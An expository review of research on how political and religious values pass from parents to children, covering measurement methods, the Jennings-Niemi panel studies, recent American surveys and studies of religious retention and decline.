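# How Much Values Pass from Parents to Children: The Evidence

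## What value transmission means and how it is measured

Value transmission is the passing of ideas about what is good or important from one generation to the next. Parents do much of it, but teachers, friends, clergy and public events also shape a child's values, and children sometimes change their parents' values. Political scientists, psychologists, sociologists, economists and geneticists have studied the process, mostly by asking parents and children the same questions and comparing their answers.

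Much of the early research was about politics. In 1959 the American social scientist Herbert Hyman reviewed the few existing studies, most of them small, and ranked the family first among the influences on how people learn their politics. In 1965 University of Michigan researchers tested this nationally by interviewing 1,669 students in their last year of high school and, separately, most of their parents. Using those interviews, Jennings and Niemi (1968) found in *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* that agreement within families ranged from strong to almost absent, depending on the question. Many researchers have since tried to explain this variation.

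### Values, attitudes, labels and behaviour

A value is a lasting, general idea of what is good or important, such as equality, while an attitude is a judgement of one particular object or policy, such as support for a higher minimum wage. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who built the most widely used theory of values, distinguishes values from attitudes and norms by their generality (Schwartz, 2022). He also stresses that people rank their values. Nearly everyone approves of kindness, safety and freedom, so individuals differ mainly in which of these they will give up for the others. His theory arranges ten basic values along two lines of conflict: openness to change against conservation (tradition, conformity, security), and concern for others against the pursuit of one's own power and success. The European Social Survey (2023), which includes a scale of Schwartz's values, likewise treats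 values as deep motivations behind attitudes, opinions and actions.

Values are only loosely linked to attitudes. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom who were asked to think of situations in which equality matters. Some thought of equal pay for women, others of racism, and others of treating all one's children alike. A daughter can therefore keep her father's regard for equality but disagree with him on nearly every policy related to it.

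Party labels and behaviour also need separate treatment. Calling oneself a Democrat expresses an attachment to a group, and a person may go to church for a spouse's sake. Researchers often call all of these "values". Jennings and Niemi used "political values" in their title, though one of their best-known results concerns party identification. A strong result for party labels is not evidence that parents pass on their deeper priorities equally well.

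### Three channels

A child can learn beliefs from anyone but inherits genes only from its parents. Researchers use terms from the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman to distinguish three routes for passing on values: vertical transmission (from parents), oblique transmission (from other adults and institutions) and horizontal transmission (from people of one's own age). One of the field's two founding models of 1973 combined vertical influence with oblique influence from randomly chosen members of the group (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024, *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*). The balance between the two determined how much variety the population kept.

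Vertical transmission tends to preserve differences between families. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (Tamariz, Walker and colleagues, 2026) explains that oblique transmission can have opposite effects. A like-minded community that influences every child usually produces uniformity and long-lived tradition, while a single teacher or celebrity who reaches many young people can change views quickly. The channels also overlap in practice, since parents choose the school and the congregation.

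### Reading a correlation and a slope

The basic unit of this research is a pair of one parent and one child who each answer the same questions. Suppose six such pairs, each from a different family, rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10, and the children's answers come out in one of two ways.

| Family | Parent | Child, version 1 | Child, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 7 |
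| C | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Start with version 1. Write each score as a distance from the average of that person's own generation. The parent in family A stands at −3 and the child at −2, and the product is 6. Added over all six families, the products come to 14. The squared distances add up to 28 for the parents and 12 for the children. Two numbers follow:

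- transmission slope = 14 / 28 = 0.50
- parent-child correlation = 14 / √(28 × 12) = 0.76

The slope of 0.50 means that when two parents differ by one point, their children differ by half a point on average. The correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely children's positions relative to other children match their parents' positions relative to other parents. A correlation of 0.76 means that when parents rate tradition higher than most parents do, their children usually rate it higher than most children do.

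Neither number reflects the fact that the children's average is two points lower, since adding two points to every child's score would leave both unchanged. A shift in a generation's average is called a mean-level change, and it can happen whatever the correlation is. Version 2 is the reverse case, with identical averages but a correlation of zero, so a parent's score doesn't help predict the child's. *Politics Across Generations* (Jennings, Stoker and Bowers, 2001) describes a somewhat similar pattern in 1965, when the two generations looked much alike in the aggregate but the match within pairs varied widely. A correlation alone therefore cannot show whether a whole population is keeping its values.

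Researchers can use an intraclass correlation to measure how close parents' and children's scores are in absolute terms. It falls when parent and child give different scores, even if their ranks agree. In its simplest form, it is about 0.39 for version 1, half the ordinary correlation.

The choice between slope and correlation matters most over long periods. A correlation depends on how spread out each generation's scores are. In version 1, it exceeds the slope because the children's scores are closer together than the parents'. Jennings and his co-authors followed families for 32 years, during which the spread of answers to many questions changed greatly, so they used slopes and rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1. For party identification in 1965, their slope was 0.56. Jennings and Niemi had earlier reported a correlation of 0.59 from the same project. Squaring that correlation gives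 0.35, so the parent's party statistically accounted for about a third of the differences among students, a high share for this field.

### Age, period and cohort

In 1965 the students were 18 and their parents were about 46 on average, so a gap between their values could be an age effect, caused by growing older, or a cohort effect, caused by being born at a different time. Comparing the students at age 50 with their parents in 1965 removes most of the age difference. But the students were 50 in 1997, so the gap could also reflect a period effect, caused by events that affect everyone at the same time.

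More data of the same kind will not solve this, because the three quantities are tied together:

age = year − birth year

Suppose regard for tradition rises by 0.05 points with each year of age, with no period or cohort effect. Now suppose that ageing has no effect, but each calendar year raises everyone's score by 0.05 and each later birth year lowers the starting score by 0.05. Both accounts predict the same score for every person in every survey. Infinitely many other combinations fit equally well, because adding a constant to the age and cohort trends and subtracting it from the period trend leaves every predicted score unchanged.

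*Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, an overview of newer methods, describes the field as stuck on this point since it began nearly a century ago. The economists James Heckman and Richard Robb, quoted by the sociologist Harding and a co-author, wrote in 1985 that analysts "want something for nothing". Researchers can get past the problem by making an assumption from outside the data, for instance that ageing past 30 has no effect on a given attitude. The problem affects only straight-line trends. If attitudes change suddenly among people of all ages in the same year, the change points to an event.

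The distinction between age and cohort differences matters for claims about "the young". *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (Kashima, 2014) reviews a dispute over whether Americans were growing more narcissistic. Some psychologists pointed out that younger people score higher than older people anyway, and that this age difference was larger than the difference between cohorts.

Two ideas about change depend on telling these effects apart. Cohort replacement changes a population's average views as older cohorts die and younger ones with different views take their place, even if nobody changes their mind. Under a common hypothesis, attitudes are most open to lasting change during the impressionable years of late adolescence and early adulthood. Researchers can't interview people who lived centuries ago, so to study transmission over such long periods they use persistence studies, which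 link a past condition to the values of people who live in the same place or descend from the same group today.

### Errors that raise or lower agreement

The cheapest way to study families is to interview only the child and ask what the parents think, but this inflates agreement. People who are unsure of a parent's view tend to assume it matches their own, so the researcher is partly comparing the child's views with themselves. Older studies relied on such recollections. When the Michigan team questioned parents and students independently, they found less agreement than those studies had led people to expect. Children's reports are still useful for measuring how they perceive their parents' views. Hatemi and Ojeda (2020), in *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization*, split transmission into recognising a parent's position and adopting it, which requires both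 the parent's answer and the child's belief about it.

Random error pulls the other way. People misread questions, or tick a box at random because they have no opinion, and such noise in either score weakens the observed link. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(parent's reliability × child's reliability)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error, and researchers often estimate it by asking the same people again some weeks later. If reliability is 0.81 for parents and 0.64 for children, researchers correct an observed correlation of 0.36 by dividing it by √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72, which gives 0.50. Only the parents' error biases the slope, so researchers divide the observed slope by 0.81.

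The correction can change the ranking of results as well as raise them. When Jennings and colleagues allowed for error by combining several questions per topic, family agreement on racial attitudes rose well above the raw figure, to about the level of party and religion. But the formula assumes that the errors of parent and child are unrelated. If the two fill in an online form side by side, they may make the same errors, and the correction then further exaggerates a link that is already overstated.

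Another problem is that a parent and child may agree only because nearly everyone does. Hanel and colleagues report that people in most countries rank benevolence, meaning care for those close to them, first among Schwartz's ten values and power last. A mother's ranking of the ten values will therefore usually correlate positively with her son's ranking, and also with that of a stranger's son. Percentages of agreement have the same problem. The ordinary parent-child correlation largely avoids it because it uses each score's distance from the generation's average.

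One remedy is to compare real families with made-up ones. Tamariz and colleagues surveyed students at an Australian university, along with their relatives and friends. They then reassigned the students to random mothers 10,000 times and measured how much higher the correlation was with real mothers than with random ones. Kashima describes a related test by the psychologist Klaus Boehnke, who matched each child with an unrelated father, mother and peer and combined their scores. The combined scores were linked to the child's values as strongly as the scores of the child's own mother, and more strongly than those of the child's own father.

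Random matching does not remove all of the wider society's influence. In the Australian data, even students' friends resembled the students' grandparents in religion, though they mostly had no direct tie, because the population is divided into religious communities. A child can therefore resemble its mother more than it resembles a random mother simply because it grew up in the same community as its mother.

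### Resemblance is not yet influence

Even if the answers are independent, measurement error is corrected and the common view is removed, a correlation of 0.50 could still arise without any parent teaching any child anything. Parents and children share genes, a neighbourhood, an income and television channels. Because people tend to have children with partners who resemble them, which is called assortative mating, a link with the father may partly be a link with the mother. Children may also influence their parents, which researchers call reverse socialization. And if a son wrongly believes that his Democratic mother is a Republican and becomes a Democrat to defy her, the accidental match would be counted as transmission.

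Twin and adoption studies account for genetic influence by estimating heritability and the effect of the shared environment. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in one population that is statistically due to genetic differences. The shared environment is everything non-genetic that makes children raised in the same home alike.

Maratia and Crocetti (2024) point out in *One way or another…or both* that similarity measured at a single moment cannot reveal a process that takes time, so researchers need repeated interviews to study the direction of influence. They questioned 809 Italian adolescents, 716 mothers and 545 fathers twice, a year apart, about policies for integrating migrants. They then predicted adolescents' second answers from both their own and their parents' first answers, and did the same for each parent. In the sample as a whole, fathers' earlier attitudes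 helped predict adolescents' later ones, but mothers' did not, and adolescents' attitudes did not predict their parents'. This is better evidence of influence than a correlation from a single survey, though something else, such as news that both father and child follow, could still change the father's attitudes first and the child's a year later.

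## Political party, ideology and opinions on issues

Many political scientists of the 1960s and 1970s agreed with Hyman that the family has the most influence on a person's politics. James Davies wrote in 1970 that most of a person's political tendencies form at home, and in 1973 Stanley Renshon called the family the most important agent of political learning. But *Family Ties* (Verba, Schlozman and Burns, 2003) found no consensus. Robert Hess and Judith Torney, who studied American elementary school children, ranked the public school first.

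The 1965 interviews were a much better test than the older studies, because parents and students answered separately. Jennings and Niemi drew a national sample of 98 high schools. Of these, 85 agreed to take part, and replacements brought the total to 97. *Student-Parent Socialization Study, 1965* (Jennings 2007) lists 1,992 parents and the 1,669 students. When both of a student's parents answered, Jennings and Niemi gave each parent-student pair half weight.

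Party identification passed on well, with the correlation of 0.59 mentioned earlier, which excludes the 2 percent of pairs in which the parent or the student had no party position. Agreement on most opinions was far weaker. Looking back in 1981, Jennings and Niemi judged the family's effects to be "markedly lower and more variable than had been assumed". Paul Beck had concluded in a 1977 literature review that, apart from party, parents had little influence on the content of their children's political choices.

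### Three generations of the same families

The students of 1965 came of age during the Vietnam War and the civil rights movement, so they may have been unusual. David Sears and Carolyn Funk suggested in 1999 that other cohorts might resemble their parents more closely. To test this, Jennings and colleagues used follow-up interviews conducted with the same students in 1973, 1982 and 1997. In 1997 the project also sent questionnaires to the former students' children aged 15 and over, which produced a second set of parent-child pairs.

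Many people dropped out of the study. Of the 1,669 students, 935 (56 percent) answered all four surveys, and 636 of the original 1,556 parent-child pairs remained. In the new generation, 768 of 1,435 children (54 percent) returned a usable questionnaire, at an average age of 23. The students who stayed had been slightly more interested in politics and slightly more liberal in 1965 than those who left, but whether a student stayed never accounted for more than 2 percent of the differences on any explicitly political measure. This suggests that dropout did little to change the political makeup of the 1965 student sample, but it cannot rule out that children who had fallen out with their parents were less likely to return a questionnaire in 1997, which would make the second set of families look closer than they were.

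Jennings and his co-authors published the final version of their analysis in 2009. It gives these transmission slopes for children in their late teens, with every measure running from 0 to 1:

| Measure | 1965 pairs | 1997 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential vote | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Party identification | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Racial attitude | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Political trust | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The 2001 working paper had given the 1965 party slope as 0.56. The four slopes rank in the same order in both sets of families, which raised their children about thirty years apart. All four are lower in 1997, so there is no sign that the students of 1965 were unusually detached from their parents. Some of the difference between the two columns may be chance, because the late teens were only some of the 768 children.

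Much of the resemblance in party disappears soon afterwards. By the mid-twenties the slope was 0.34 for the 1965 pairs and 0.37 for the 1997 pairs. The fall in the 1965 pairs is more convincing because it compares the same people in 1965 and 1973. In the 1997 pairs, the teenagers and the people in their twenties are different people in the same survey.

After 1973, agreement between parents and children declined much more slowly. At 50, the former students still showed reasonably strong traces of their parents' 1965 positions on the measures where agreement had started high. They did not generally return to their parents' views in middle age, even though they were by then about as old as their parents had been in 1965.

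On a few questions, parents and children instead came to agree more. Their views on school prayer, and on business compared with labour, matched somewhat better in a later survey than in 1965 when researchers compared parents' and children's answers from the same year. School prayer was a subject of loud public dispute throughout the period, and by the later survey many of the former students had school-age children. Some of the later agreement may therefore come from similar people reacting similarly to the same events, rather than from anything the parents did after 1965.

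### What a slope of 0.5 means for one family

The usual American party question has seven positions, from strong Democrat through independent to strong Republican, so the two ends are six steps apart. With a slope of 0.5, the children of strong Democrats and the children of strong Republicans are three steps apart on average. If the average child is an independent, the average for children of strong Democrats is halfway between a plain Democrat and an independent who leans Democratic.

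Individual children vary widely around these averages. If both generations' answers are equally spread out, the correlation is also 0.5, and the parent's position accounts for 0.5² = 25 percent of the variance in children's answers. Among children whose parents hold the same position, the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87 of that among all children, so knowing the parent's position narrows the range of likely answers by only 13 percent.

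It is also possible to work out how often parent and child fall on the same side of their own generation's average. For bell-shaped scores with a correlation of r, and the angle in radians:

share on the same side = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that parent and child fall on the same side of the median in about two families in three, compared with one in two by chance. For a correlation of 0.17, roughly the figure for political trust in 1965, the share is 55 percent. These are rough guides because answers about party don't follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.5 is large by the standards of this research, but it is compatible with many Republican mothers having Democratic sons.

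### Why party passes on better than trust in government

Jennings and colleagues noticed that parents and children agree most about things that are concrete, long-lived and emotionally charged. They explain this with social learning theory, the idea that people learn by watching others and noticing what earns approval. Children can learn a view this way only if the parent holds it steadily and expresses it often, and the child understands it correctly. Party loyalty meets these conditions well. A party's name stays the same for decades, every election gives parents a reason to praise or criticize it, and even a child who knows nothing about tax policy can tell which party the parents support.

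Trust in government is much harder for children to pick up from their parents. The study measured it with five questions, including whether officials are crooked, whether they waste tax money and whether a few big interests run the government. A father may complain about government waste but also defend the president, and it isn't obvious what his daughter should conclude. Trust in the federal government also fell steeply across the country during the study, so news from Washington clearly affected people's trust regardless of what their parents thought.

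Parents can pass on their political views without trying to. In a survey of 3,757 parents reported in Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* (2023), only 16 percent said it was extremely or very important that their children grow up to share their political views. They cared far more about honesty and hard work. Hess and Torney had earlier distinguished deliberate teaching from imitation and proposed a third route, in which children apply expectations from family life to politics. A child used to strict obedience at home might, for example, defer to political leaders. This could in principle shape abstract attitudes such as trust, but Verba and colleagues note that there is very little direct evidence for it.

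Poor measurement could partly explain why parents and children agree less on issues than on party. In a 1964 essay on which Jennings and Niemi drew, Philip Converse argued that much of the public has no stable opinions on many issues. Jennings and Niemi's interviews are consistent with this. On two of the issues they had to drop 10 and 19 percent of the pairs because the parent or the student declined to take a position, and many of the others chose a middle answer. In 1980 Russell Dalton reanalysed the interviews with a method that corrects for unreliable answers and found more agreement between parents and children.

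This matters most for racial attitudes, where the correction described earlier raised parent-child agreement to about the same level as for party. The low raw slope in the table is therefore weak evidence that parents fail to pass on such attitudes. The result for trust is harder to attribute to noise, because the trust measure already combines five questions.

The explanation doesn't fit every result. Political knowledge has little to do with emotion, yet it was among the measures with the highest agreement in 1965. Interest in politics was among the lowest, even though educated parents tend to be interested in politics and to have educated children. Jennings and colleagues call this perhaps their most puzzling low figure, but add that agreement is higher under some conditions, such as in homes where people talk a lot about politics.

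Evidence from other countries supports the idea that families can pass on a political label only if it lasts. Anders Westholm and Niemi reported in 1992 that agreement within families also depends on a country's party system. In France, where parties have often split, merged and changed their names, Annick Percheron and Jennings found in 1981 that families passed on a position on the left-right scale more than loyalty to a party. Outside the United States, parents and children who show little agreement on party may therefore still agree a good deal on ideology.

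### Politics or social class?

Parents and children usually share a social class, and class affects how people vote. Two generations of a working-class family could both be Democrats because they have the same economic interests, even if the children learned nothing about politics at home. Jennings and colleagues regard this as a prominent rival to their own account. They cite earlier research, some of it by Jennings, in which children's politics followed their parents' politics much more closely than their parents' social and economic position. Class alone is therefore unlikely to explain why parents and children tend to support the same party, although this comparison does not test whether genes play a role.

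Parents seem to influence which political side a child takes mainly through their own politics, but schooling seems to be the main way they influence whether the child takes part. Verba and colleagues used a 1990 survey in which American adults described their own political activity and the homes they grew up in. Among those from the least political homes, 43 percent did something political besides voting, compared with 69 percent of those from the most political homes. But the parents in political homes were also better educated. In the quarter of the sample with the best-educated parents, 80 percent had finished high school themselves, compared with 28 percent in the quarter with the least-educated parents. Verba and colleagues conclude that the advantages that come with education affect political activity more than the example of active parents does.

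### Recent American surveys

Newer surveys report much higher agreement on party than the slopes might suggest, but they measure it in different ways. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,811 pairs of one parent and one teenager in 2019, and counted people who only lean towards a party as belonging to it. *Generation Z's Views on Generational Change and the Challenges and Opportunities Ahead*, published by the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) in January 2024 and summarised by Deseret News, relied on teenagers' reports of their parents' party. Cox (2024), in *Why Republican Parents Raise Democratic Daughters*, asked adults to recall how their parents had voted. Keskintürk, Johnston and Vaisey (2026), in *The Emerging Structure of Political Preferences in Childhood*, questioned children aged 10 to 12, an age group that researchers had mostly ignored, and one parent of each child.

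| Survey | Who answered | Same party as the parents |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | A parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17 | 81% of teens with a Republican parent, 89% with a Democratic parent |
| PRRI | Teenagers aged 13 to 17 | 87% of Republican teens, 86% of Democratic teens |
| Cox | Adults | 57% of those whose parents consistently voted Republican, 62% Democratic |
| Keskintürk and colleagues | A parent and a child aged 10 to 12 | 53% of children whose parent identifies with a party |

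The Pew figures are the most useful for comparison with the older research, because both members of each pair answered for themselves. If every teenager who did not match a Republican parent was a Democrat, 19 percent of Republican parents had Democratic children, compared with 89 percent of Democratic parents. The slope for being a Democrat would then be 0.89 − 0.19 = 0.70, well above 0.47, and it would be higher still if some of the 19 percent had no party. Parents and children may have become more alike as the parties moved further apart, but the comparison is unreliable because Pew's teenagers were younger than the high school seniors, and a teenager who barely leans Democratic counts as a full match for a strongly Democratic parent.

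PRRI's percentages look similar, but they include only teenagers who have already chosen a party, so the son of Republicans who now calls himself an independent does not lower the Republican figure. PRRI found that 51 percent of teenagers identify with neither major party. Teenagers' reports of their parents' views also tend to exaggerate agreement, as the first section explained. Even so, fewer teenagers may now see themselves as like their parents. The Up and Up's *An ideological shift?* describes a Gallup survey from late 2023 in which teenagers were nine percentage points less likely than millennials to say their views were about the same as their parents'.

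Cox's lower figures fit the decline after the teenage years, although they rest on memory and leave out people who only lean towards a party. Most strikingly, among young adults with Republican parents, 67 percent of the men but only 44 percent of the women call themselves Republicans. Among those with Democratic parents, men and women hardly differ, and 73 percent of the women are Democrats. In 1965, Jennings and Niemi found that agreement varied little with the sex of the parent or the student.

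Cox suggests abortion, the party's position on gay and transgender rights, and Donald Trump as reasons for the gap. These are plausible, but his survey does not test them against each other. He also found that only 37 percent of college-educated women from Republican homes were still Republicans, compared with 65 percent of those with less education, while education made very little difference among men. If liberal professors were the main cause, education would probably have had a bigger effect on men.

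The gap between party and issues already appears in the survey of younger children. Keskintürk and colleagues questioned 228 children in North Carolina between October 2024 and August 2025. The children answered on a video call with a member of the research team, who told them not to ask anyone for help. Parents and children agreed closely about Trump, Kamala Harris and the two parties, and fairly well about abortion, immigration and guns. On most other issues, such as the government's role in health care or jobs, the correlation between parents' and children's answers was below about 0.25.

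Most of the ten-year-olds gave an opinion on every issue, and on most issues more of them had an opinion than had a party. About 36 percent answered "don't know" or skipped the question when asked for their party, which probably explains much of the low 53 percent match. Roughly 70 percent did so when asked whether they were liberal or conservative. The children's opinions still lined up loosely from left to right, with an average correlation between items of 0.24, compared with 0.47 among their parents. Children may start with a feeling about parties and candidates and fit their opinions to it later, though a single survey cannot show which comes first.

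About 95 percent of the parents had a college degree, and the survey began during a presidential campaign. Keskintürk and colleagues think this inflated both the number of opinions the children held and how consistent those opinions were with one another, so in a more ordinary sample the children's views on issues would probably be even less settled.

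## Religious identity, belief and practice

The conditions that help party loyalty pass from parent to child are even stronger for religion, since a church can keep its name for centuries and parents can show their commitment every week. Parents also want their children to resemble them in religion. Storm and Voas (2012), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Religious Service Attendance*, point out that parents usually hope their children will be healthier and better educated than they are, but are happiest when the children are about as religious as they are. If families struggle to preserve religion, they will probably struggle more with vaguer values.

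Researchers measure three aspects of religion: the label people give themselves, what they believe, and what they do, usually how often they attend services. A devout Catholic mother may have a daughter who calls herself Catholic but doubts that God exists and goes to Mass only at Christmas. The mother has passed on the label but little of her belief or practice.

### How many people keep the label

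Pew Research Center surveyed 36,908 American adults in 2023 and 2024 for its Religious Landscape Study. *Religious switching* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) uses the survey to compare people's childhood religion with their current one. The two differ for 35 percent of adults if all Protestants are counted as one group, so that a Methodist who becomes a Baptist has not switched. The figure rises to 49 percent if each family of Protestant denominations is counted separately, and so are atheists, agnostics and people who are "nothing in particular".

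A group's retention rate is the share of people who grew up in it and still belong to it as adults. The rate is 82 percent for Hindus, 77 percent for Muslims, 76 percent for Jews, 73 percent for people who grew up without a religion, 70 percent for Protestants and 57 percent for Catholics. These figures depend on what adults say about their childhood. For example, a man with no religion whose parents were Methodists in name only may say he grew up without one, which would inflate the retention rates of both Protestants and the unaffiliated.

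In Pew Research Center's *How parents are raising their children, religiously*, 81 percent of parents with children under 18 said their children shared their religion, compared with 64 percent of parents whose children had all grown up. Parents largely decide the religion of a child at home, so the second figure is a better guide to how often a shared religion lasts into adulthood. According to The Baptist Paper's *New report why do some stay in the religion of their childhood*, Pew found that 85 percent of people who had switched religion did so before they turned 30, including 46 percent who switched as children or teenagers.

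### Churchgoing and the importance of religion

Pew's 2019 survey of parents and teenagers covered religion as well as politics. Pew Research Center (2020) found that 44 percent of the teenagers and 43 percent of the parents went to services at least once a month. But National Catholic Reporter noted that 43 percent of the parents called religion very important to them, compared with only 24 percent of the teenagers. Many 15-year-olds go to church because their parents take them, so their attendance is a poor predictor of whether they will go at 35.

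Smith and Smith (2026), in *Passing the Torch*, studied people in their thirties and forties who had grown up Christian. They estimate that 26 percent of those whose parents attended church weekly now do so themselves, compared with 12 percent of those whose parents did not. Treated as a transmission slope, the difference is 0.14, far below the 0.70 for political party among Pew's teenagers, who still lived at home. Children of weekly churchgoers are about twice as likely as others to attend weekly, but about three-quarters of them don't. Less demanding forms of religion are passed on more often. Nearly two-thirds of the children of parents who called religion very important say the same as adults, and 47 percent of the children of parents who prayed daily also pray daily.

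The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, produced this report with Communio, a ministry that trains churches to share the Gospel. The report ends with advice to parents and pastors, and both sponsors have an interest in showing that parents' efforts make a difference. The 26 percent figure is still fairly reliable, because the children's ages match those in a national study that interviewed a parent in 1994–95 and the children in 2016–18. The figure therefore does not seem to depend on anyone's memory of childhood.

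Other parts of the report do rely on people's memories of childhood, including its use of a Communio survey of 31,232 people from nearly 100 congregations, 86 percent of whom attend at least weekly. A survey of churchgoers misses nearly everyone who gave up religion, which can produce odd results. *Want your kids to keep their faith?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another analysis of Communio data in which people whose mothers had often gone to church attended slightly less than others, possibly because people from unreligious homes appear in such a survey only if they have become keen churchgoers.

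### The Longitudinal Study of Generations

The Longitudinal Study of Generations avoids much of this trouble, because parents and children have answered for themselves over several decades. The sociologist Vern Bengtson started it in Southern California at the beginning of the 1970s. According to Warner's *Patience May Be Rewarded*, Bengtson's team recruited 358 families through men who belonged to a large health plan. The families had 2,044 members, from grandparents to grandchildren. The team planned only a single survey, mainly about mental health. Fifteen years later the National Institute on Aging began to pay for follow-ups, and great-grandchildren joined from 1991. By 2005 the team had completed eight waves, and more than 3,500 people had taken part.

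Bengtson compared how closely parents and their young adult children resembled each other in religion in 1970 and in 2005. He expected the resemblance to have weakened because divorce had become more common and churches had lost influence. Deseret News' *Faith in the family* (2013) reports only a small decline in the share of pairs with the same religious tradition, from about seven in ten in 1970 to six in ten in 2005. But the parent-child correlation was higher in 2005 for how religious people considered themselves and how important they thought religion was in public life.

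Bengtson told Frykholm (2013), in *Families of faith*, that agreement with specific statements of belief was the religious trait least likely to pass from parents to children. He distrusted his evidence for this because he had only a few questions on belief, which he had written in 1970. He doubted that a 19-year-old decades later would know what to make of a statement that God exists in the form the Bible describes. About half of parents and children agreed on that item, but this means little unless we know how often unrelated people would agree.

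In 1970 the families were disproportionately white, unionised and working or middle class compared with the United States as a whole, and by 2005 the study badly under-represented poorer and less educated people. This skew matters for two of Bengtson's best-known claims, that it was almost impossible for a child of a Mormon family not to become a Mormon, and that more than 80 percent of Mormon parents in his 2005 data had children who kept the faith. Pew's national retention rate for Latter-day Saints is 54 percent.

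His other claim was that most people without a religion were raised without one, rather than rebelling against a religious upbringing. In his sample, nearly 60 percent of the young adults with no religion had inherited this from their parents. But in Pew's survey of American adults of all ages, 20.2 percent had become unaffiliated, while only about 9 percent had grown up unaffiliated and stayed that way. More than two-thirds of unaffiliated Americans had therefore left a religion. Bengtson's claim may become true as more unaffiliated people have children, but it does not explain how the group grew so large.

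Later researchers have used the study to look at more than two generations at once. Silverstein, in *Religious Continuity and Discontinuity in Three-Generation Families*, combined attendance, self-rated religiousness, literal belief in the Bible and support for religion in public life into one score. He measured grandparents in 1971, parents in 1988 and grandchildren in 2005. The following figures show how far a score rises, in standard deviations, when the older relative's score is one standard deviation higher:

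- grandparent to parent = 0.32
- parent to grandchild = 0.38
- grandparent to grandchild, with the parent's score held constant = 0.10

Grandparents' influence through the parent is 0.32 × 0.38 = 0.12. Adding the direct link between grandparent and grandchild raises the total to 0.22, nearly twice as much, though resemblance still fades quickly over two generations. The direct link could come from grandparents taking children to church. It could also come from measurement error, because a grandparent's answers may contain information about a parent's religiousness that the parent's own answers missed.

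Silverstein, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Transmission of Religiosity Across Generations*, extended the analysis to 8,341 parent-child pairs from four generations, surveyed between 1971 and 2016, using people's ratings of their own religiousness. Parents' religiousness predicted their children's less well for baby-boomer children than for the previous cohort. It was a better predictor when parent and child felt close, and for biological and adopted children than for stepchildren.

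The result for baby boomers is consistent with Bengtson's finding of little change. His young adults of 1970 were mostly baby boomers, so a fall between the previous cohort and theirs would have come before his first comparison. However, the evidence for such a fall is limited because the two cohorts were first surveyed at different ages, the older one in middle age and the boomers in their teens and twenties.

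In August 2026 the same group published *Tracing the Religious Life Course in an American Baby-Boom Cohort* (Silverstein, Hwang and colleagues), a study of 385 of these boomers, who were 16 to 26 in 1971. Parents' religiousness in 1971 still predicted their children's beliefs and practices in old age. The link ran through the children's own religiousness earlier in life. Religious parents tended to have children who were religious as young adults, and those children tended to stay religious in midlife and afterwards. Parents' lasting effect therefore seems to depend on how religious their children have become by early adulthood. Twin studies of religiosity suggest that genes shared by parents and children could produce part of this pattern.

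### Decline between generations

If people mostly keep the religion they have as young adults, a country can become less religious mainly because less religious generations replace older, more religious ones. Voas and Crockett (2005) concluded in *Religion in Britain* that this happened in Britain. They found that only about half of parental religiosity passes to children, while the absence of religion almost always does. Parents passed on belief as poorly as belonging, which counts against the popular idea that the British have left their churches but kept their faith.

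Crockett and Voas (2006) returned to the question in *Generations of decline*, using data from the major British social surveys. They found that affiliation, attendance and belief all fell at nearly the same rate from one generation to the next. Britons did not become more religious as they grew older, so the ageing of the population did not offset the decline. The Conversation's *Hard evidence is Christianity dying in Britain*, which uses surveys from 1983 to 2011, similarly reports that attendance fell chiefly because more and more adults had never started going.

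A generational difference is the simpler explanation for the British pattern, because age and period effects could produce it only by cancelling each other out within each cohort for decades. The American evidence is less direct. Bengtson predicted in 2013 that baby boomers would return to church as they retired, but 28 percent of adults surveyed by Pew say they have become more religious over their lives and 29 percent say they have become less religious.

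Storm and Voas tested whether religious decline between generations means that parents have lost influence. They used a 2008 survey of nearly 60,000 people in 40 countries, who reported how often they attended services and how often each parent had done so during their childhood. On a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (several times a week), the parents averaged 4.56 and the respondents 3.66. Of the respondents, 46.5 percent attended less than their parents had and 21.9 percent attended more, but in most families the change was small.

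The transmission slope was roughly one half and was about the same for people under 30 as for people over 60. It was also nearly the same in the United States and Britain. Americans attended church more than Britons by 1.64 points if their parents had never gone and by 1.62 points if their parents had gone weekly. Attendance was therefore lower in Britain, but parents made about the same difference in both countries.

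Respondents reported both their own churchgoing and their parents', so people who exaggerate one may also exaggerate the other. Storm and Voas argue that this bias affects parents and children equally. If so, it would not change the average gap between them, but it could still inflate the slope relating children's churchgoing to their parents'. It seems less likely to inflate the slope by the same amount in very different countries, so the finding that parental influence is similar everywhere looks more reliable than the exact size of the slope.

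Religious conviction may weaken for different reasons than attendance at services. *Cohort Succession, Intergenerational Transmission, and the Decline of Religion*, an American study, finds that the characteristics of individuals and their families account for the decline in attendance within families, but for little of the decline in how strongly people consider themselves religious.

A German-led project shows how much politics can affect parents' own religiosity. University of Münster's *Families play a key role in passing on religion* (2025) describes surveys and three-generation family interviews in Germany, Finland, Italy, Canada and Hungary. In all five countries, parents were most likely to pass on their religion when the family prayed or sang together and both parents belonged to the same denomination, and mothers usually played the largest part. In East Germany, whose communist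 government campaigned against religion, a break in transmission was already visible among people born before 1948. Of the youngest East Germans surveyed, born between 1985 and 2003, half had parents who were already non-religious. In the west, about 70 percent of the same age group belonged to a denomination and had at least one parent who did.

The Münster researchers also found that younger people who had stopped going to church still held values such as charity, solidarity and tolerance, which their parents had justified on religious grounds. This may mean that values can persist after religious practice stops. But most people in these countries approve of these values, so the children could have learned them at school or from friends.

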